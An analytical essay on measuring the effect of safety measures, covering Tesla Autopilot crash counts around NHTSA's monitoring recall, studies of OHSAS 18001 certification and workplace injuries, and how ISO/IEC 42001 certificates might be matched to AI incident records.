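Frontal crashes fell by 60%, mostly because people used Autopilot half as much. Per mile, they fell by 20%. Better monitoring of the Tesla's driver should do little to stop other drivers from hitting the car from behind, yet those crashes also fell by 20% per mile. Most likely, the company now hears about fewer crashes of every kind, and this accounts for the whole per-mile fall in frontal crashes. If rear-end crashes had stayed at 0.20 per million miles, the 20% per-mile fall in frontal crashes would have been reasonable evidence that monitoring helped.

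The rear-end crashes serve the same purpose here as start-up failures did for medical devices. There were two frontal crashes for every rear-end crash both before and after. An analyst can compare these ratios without knowing the mileage, because mileage and reporting affect both types of crash alike. This is useful for Tesla, whose mileage figures are not public.

Even this ratio can mislead, as the real data show. In NHTSA's earlier period, there were 143 frontal crashes and 83 in which another driver was at fault, a ratio of 1.7. In the later period, there were 68 and 82, a ratio of 0.8. The ratio halved before the recall, and chance is an unlikely explanation (95% confidence interval for the change 0.32 to 0.73). If Tesla had updated its monitoring in August 2022, someone might well have credited the update with halving the crashes it was meant to prevent.

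The way NHTSA gathered the cases may explain the shift. The investigation started from crashes into emergency vehicles, which are frontal crashes, so the earlier group may contain unusually many frontal crashes. The later group came from reports that manufacturers must file under a standing federal order, and NHTSA often had to rely on Tesla's own description of the crash. Tesla's software also kept changing. A good comparison would use data from the same source for several periods before the recall to see whether the ratio was already falling.

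The comparison would also need enough crashes to detect a fall. With 68 frontal crashes in the year before and 34 in the year after, at equal mileage, the ratio would be 0.5 with an interval of about 0.33 to 0.75, which would be clear evidence of a fall. With 51 crashes in the year after, a drop of a quarter, the interval would run from 0.52 to 1.08 and include 1, which means no change.

### Twenty crashes after the update

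When NHTSA opened the new investigation, it had identified 20 relevant crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override of Autosteer.

Without the miles driven, the crash counts can't show whether the recall worked. The three types of crash averaged about 17 a month in the year to August 2023, and the 20 crashes in the four and a half months after the recall average about four a month, which would be a fall of about three quarters. But NHTSA called its count preliminary, reports take time to arrive, and not every car had the update from the start. The continued crashes don't show that the recall failed either, because some crashes would continue even after a fix that prevented most of them.

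The mix of crashes should be less sensitive to mileage. Frontal crashes made up 45% of the 467 earlier crashes and 45% of the 20 later ones, which suggests that the update had no particular effect on them. But their share was only 31% in the last year before the recall, and compared with that year alone, they became relatively more common. Both comparisons are very weak. If the update had halved frontal crashes without affecting other crashes, the expected frontal share would have dropped from 45% to 29%, but there would still have been about a 10% chance of seeing nine or more among the 20 later crashes.

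The other two types are also a poor comparison group, because one part of the recall was supposed to reduce accidental overrides and Tesla separately released an update to reduce crashes caused by aquaplaning. If all three types fell by half, their proportions would stay the same. Crashes caused by other drivers would be a better comparison, but NHTSA's early count for updated cars doesn't include them.

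### Where the investigation stands

In a May 2024 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for most of the information a proper test requires. It requested Autopilot mileage by month before the recall and by week after it, split between cars with and without the update, for each model and hardware version. It also asked how Tesla learns about crashes and whether those methods have changed.

The weekly split is particularly valuable because Tesla sent out the update in stages, so for a while cars with and without it were on the road in the same weather and under the same reporting rules. Comparing them within each model and hardware version would avoid many of the problems of comparing one year with another. But that period was short. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 90% of the cars had the update by the end of March 2024 and 99% by the end of 2025. The few cars still without it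 are probably unusual, for example because their owners seldom drive them or connect them to the internet.

Tesla first replied on 1 July 2024. It requested confidentiality for the entire reply, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024), so no public version exists. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began looking at the fix.

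The recall does not yet establish whether weak driver monitoring predicts crashes with inattentive drivers. NHTSA makes a good case that Autopilot's monitoring let inattentive drivers continue and that some of them died in crashes they had time to avoid. But it doesn't show how many of those crashes stronger monitoring would have prevented, and no public crash rates are available to measure the effect of the one large change in monitoring.

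Data from new Teslas will be of limited help. In January 2026 Tesla stopped including Autosteer as standard, and Electrek (2026) reports that buyers who want the car to steer itself on highways must now pay for the company's more advanced software. Drivers who use automated steering in new Teslas will therefore differ from earlier drivers, and so will the system they supervise. The best evidence is probably still the mileage data from the winter of 2023–24, which NHTSA has requested but the public can't see.

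## Injury rates at workplaces certified to a safety management standard

The public can't compare Tesla's crash rates before and after the recall, but researchers have made this kind of comparison for workplace injuries. The safeguard they studied is certification, which requires a company to satisfy an outside auditor that its safety management system meets a published standard.

These studies are the closest precedent for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Most of them concern OHSAS 18001, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in 1999 and which ISO 45001 began to replace in 2018. BSI's *Does BS OHSAS 18001 work?* quotes the older standard as saying that it "does not state specific [occupational health and safety] performance criteria". A company with many injuries can therefore earn the certificate if it has the required processes. An ISO/IEC 42001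 audit is similar. According to the consultancy KPMG (2025), the auditor checks a company's documents, then checks that the company has put them into practice, and returns for follow-up audits.

### The US study

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined records from some of the world's largest certification companies with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 1995 to 2016. Martin Cottam, who chairs ISO's committee on workplace safety, described an earlier version of the study in a podcast, LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022). Ten certifiers supplied the name, address and certification date of every US site they had certified to the standard, just over 1,300 sites. The Bureau surveys nearly 230,000 randomly chosen sites a year, and the law requires private companies to answer, so the data include workplaces where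 nobody was hurt.

The sites that went on to get certified already had fewer injuries than comparable sites. According to Cottam, each additional injury or illness was associated with 21% lower odds that a site would get certified in the next two years, and each additional case serious enough to involve lost working time with 36% lower odds. A site with three more injuries or illnesses than an otherwise similar one would have about half the odds of certification (0.79³ = 0.49).

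The researchers estimated what happened after certification by pairing each certified site with a similar uncertified one. BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* puts the number of certified sites in this comparison at roughly 300. The number is probably that low because the Bureau's random sample missed many of the others. Certification reduced injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by an estimated 24%. The earlier version also reported 19% fewer cases involving time off work, but its estimate for the most severe injuries was imprecise.

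A 20% reduction means sites without the certificate have 1.25 times the injury rate they would have with it. This is a much weaker association than the roughly threefold difference in recalls between medical devices with and without a clinical study, but the injury study's design does more to rule out other explanations.

### Separating selection from effect

The researchers combined two techniques. Propensity score matching uses characteristics such as industry and size to estimate each site's probability of getting certified, then pairs certified and uncertified sites with similar probabilities. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group's injury rate changed over the same period. The figures in this invented example are injuries per 100 workers a year.

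| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified sites | 5.0 | 3.6 | −1.4 |
| Matched uncertified sites | 5.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| All uncertified sites | 8.0 | 7.2 | −0.8 |

In the "after" column alone, certified sites had half as many injuries as uncertified ones (3.6 versus 7.2). *Enhancing OSH Performance*, a study of the successor standard, compared certified and uncertified organisations and found lower injury rates among the certified ones. But most of such a gap can come from selection, meaning that safer sites are more likely to seek a certificate.

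In the example, the injury rate at the matched sites fell by 0.5, perhaps because machines became safer everywhere. The rate at certified sites would probably have fallen by the same amount without certification, but it fell by 1.4. The estimated effect of certification is therefore 0.9, which is 20% of the 4.5 injuries expected without it. The other 2.7 of the 3.6-point gap between certified sites and all uncertified sites is due to selection.

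A customer looking for a safe supplier can use the whole gap in injury rates between certified and uncertified sites, whatever its cause. A government that made certification compulsory would get only the reduction that certification itself causes. If that reduction were again 20%, the rate at the uncertified sites would fall from 7.2 to about 5.8, still far above the 3.6 at sites that chose to certify. Customers could also no longer use the certificate to identify safer sites, because every site would have one.

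The method assumes that without certification, injury rates in the two groups would have changed by the same amount. Suppose a new manager buys better equipment and also applies for the certificate. The equipment prevents the injuries, but the calculation counts the reduction as an effect of certification. Matching can't correct for this unless the data include the change of manager.

Matching can also create a false effect. Suppose certified sites average 4 injuries per 100 workers in the long run and uncertified sites average 6. A researcher matches them on a single year in which both had 4. Many of the uncertified sites were lucky that year, so their average rises to 5 the next year, while the certified sites stay at 4. Certification then seems to have cut injuries by 20% even though it did nothing. Toffel says his team looked several years back, which should reduce this problem because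 luck tends to even out over time.

### No further fall in Denmark

A larger Danish study, *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), found no improvement after certification. It linked a national register of certified workplaces to insurance records of accidents from 2010 to 2018, and compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 matched uncertified ones.

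| | Rate of severe accidents relative to uncertified workplaces | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before certification | 0.86 | 0.76 to 0.98 |
| Three years after certification | 0.85 | 0.75 to 0.97 |

The certified workplaces had 14% fewer severe accidents two years before they got the certificate and 15% fewer three years after. This is a relative fall of about 1% (0.85 divided by 0.86). A rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent gives a range from an 18% fall to an 18% rise, so a 20% fall in severe accidents looks unlikely, though it is only just outside the range. The researchers also found no decrease in reportable accidents overall.

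Selection may not explain the whole 14% gap because, as Dyreborg and colleagues point out, workplaces may have improved while preparing for certification. For example, a factory might start preparing in 2012, lower its accident rate from 5.0 to 4.3 by 2013, and receive its certificate in 2015. A comparison of 2013 with 2018 would show no effect, even though the preparations had cut the accident rate by 14%. Accident rates from several years earlier would help distinguish the two explanations, because a gap that existed long before anyone started preparing is more likely to be selection.

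The American selection result has the same weakness. A site with few injuries in the two years before certification may always have been safe, or it may already have been adopting the standard.

*Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* (Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces in which certified workplaces reported more effort than uncertified ones, both on safety procedures and on the substance of safety work. These self-reports don't settle whether certified workplaces have fewer injuries, because companies that prepare for audits have more reason to document their effort, and more effort doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents.

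### Certificates that change little

In *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019) found a weak link between certification and accidents, using a Spanish government survey of 5,147 companies that counted 1,898 as certified. They suggest one possible reason is that some companies may adopt the standard mainly to improve their image.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified | Not certified |
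|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant, and certified companies did worse. This is weak evidence that certification is dangerous, because the averages appear to give every company equal weight, so one death at a certified company with two employees would add 0.26 to the certified average. Certified companies were also larger, and a company with 500 workers is more likely to have a death in a given year than one with 50.

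The differences between industries were much larger. In construction, 45% of companies counted as certified and there were 150 minor accidents per 1,000 employees. In public administration and education, 29% counted as certified and there were 18 minor accidents per 1,000 employees. Across 51 industries, those with more accidents tended to have a higher share of certified companies. This is consistent with the American finding that safer sites are more likely to certify, because that finding compares similar sites. Dangerous industries may face more pressure to certify, and the safest companies within each industry may find it easiest. Within Spanish construction, certified companies had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified ones had 186. However, the certified companies were also bigger, and bigger companies tended to have lower rates.

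Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues emphasise that certification, industry and size together explained only 4.8% of the variation in minor accidents. Certification could still have a large effect. A company with ten workers might expect 0.6 minor accidents, so its recorded rate will usually be either zero or at least 100 per 1,000 workers. Chance will account for most of the variation among companies this small, even if certification prevents many accidents.

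The number of certified companies is also suspiciously high. If 37% of the 1.12 million companies the survey represents had been certified, Spain alone would have had over 410,000 certified companies. The successor standard had about 600,000 certificates worldwide at the end of 2025. The survey deliberately included more large companies, which may account for some of the excess. But the researchers checked answers against outside data only when possible, and some managers probably reported certificates they didn't have. Such errors would make certified and uncertified companies look more alike than they are.

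Research on other standards supports the idea that companies certify without changing their practices. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite several studies of ISO 9001 (quality management) and ISO 14001 (environmental management) that found that results depend largely on how a company implements the standard. *Making occupational health and safety management systems ‘work’*, a 2020 review of research on OHSAS 18001, similarly concluded that the standard succeeds only under certain conditions inside a company.

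An average effect can hide differences between certified sites. A 20% fall in injuries could mean that every site improved by a fifth, or that 60% of them changed how they work and cut injuries by a third while the other 40% only wrote the documents. In the second case, the certificate is a poor guide to any one company, and a stricter audit could make it a better one.

### One certificate, many controls

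The American study supports the claim that the management system as a whole prevents injuries, and the Danish study is evidence against a large effect after certification. Neither can show which part of the system prevented which injury. A guard on a metal press should prevent crushed hands, and training in lifting should prevent back injuries, but a company preparing for an audit may introduce both at once. Even if crushed hands then became rarer and back injuries didn't, the certificate alone wouldn't show whether the guard or some other new measure was responsible. The American study's published estimates group injuries by severity rather than by cause, so they don't test whether particular measures prevent particular types of injury.

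Two other studies suggest that the benefits of certification, if real, may be quite general. In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) studied 211 US manufacturers and found that safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability all improved after certification. Levine and Toffel compared nearly 1,000 matched companies in California and found that injury rates fell slightly among those that adopted ISO 9001, a quality management standard (summarised in Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues). Formal procedures might help with many things, or companies might seek certificates when their management is improving anyway. Sales could also have risen because some customers require their suppliers to be certified.

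The same problem would arise with ISO/IEC 42001. If certified companies had fewer AI failures, the cause could be any of its 38 controls, some combination of them, or the attention that an audit brings. Each company's statement of applicability, which justifies the controls it includes or leaves out, would allow a finer comparison. A researcher could check whether certified companies that left out impact assessments had more discriminatory decisions than other certified companies, but no more data leaks. The comparison would still need care, because companies are supposed to leave out controls irrelevant to their risks, so those without an impact assessment may rarely use AI to make decisions about people.

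### Uptake of ISO/IEC 42001

ISO's annual survey of certificates covered ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, for the first time in its 2025 edition, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), an announcement from an international accreditation association. The survey counted more than 3.28 million valid certificates across all the standards it covers. ISO 9001, ISO 14001 and ISO 45001 account for about 2.95 million of them, which leaves roughly 330,000 for all the other standards, including ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. That standard had 96,709 certificates in 2024, according to GlobalSTD's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013&2022 Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025). ISO/IEC 42001 must therefore have far fewer certificates than ISO 45001, which has 599,532, and probably accounts for only a small fraction of the 330,000.

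Certification to the AI standard is still new. ISO (2025) published its requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems in July 2025. BSI (2025) became the first certifier with British accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 that November. The standard itself dates from December 2023, so no company could have held a certificate for three years by the end of November 2026. A study with the same follow-up period as the Danish one is therefore not yet possible.

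### Matching certificates to AI incidents

Researchers could start matching companies' certificates to incident records now. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* directs people to CertSearch, a global database of certificates from accredited certifiers, run by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). Users can look up companies, check whether their certificates are valid, and receive alerts when a certificate expires or a certifier suspends or withdraws it. A researcher who recorded these changes would know which certificates were valid when an incident happened. For earlier years, researchers would do better to get certificate dates from the certifiers, as the American team did, or from an official register. The University of Southern Denmark describes a project that uses the Danish authorities' register for this.

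Matching incidents to certificates correctly requires knowing the product as well as the company, because a certificate may cover only some of a company's products. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced a certificate in November 2024 that covers Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. If an incident database names Amazon after a fault in an Amazon warehouse robot, matching by company would count the incident against a certificate that doesn't cover the robot. Many entries in the AI Incident Database also don't name a company.

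Because a certificate can cover only some of a company's products, a researcher could also compare incidents involving its certified and uncertified products before and after the audit. Both groups would have the same top management and similar press attention, although the company probably chose to certify the products that were easiest to get through an audit.

Any such study would also need the number of AI systems each company runs, as a comparison of Tesla's crashes needs the number of miles driven.

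Even with good matches, publicly reported AI incidents may be too rare to reveal a difference. Suppose 2% of uncertified companies have such an incident in a year, and certification cuts this to 1.6%, the same 20% reduction as in the American study. With 1,000 companies in each group, 16 certified and 20 uncertified companies would have incidents. The relative risk would be 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 1.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need around 17,500 companies in each group, or the same number of company-years over a longer period. Insurers' claims records might contain more incidents per company, since they include failures that never reach the news.
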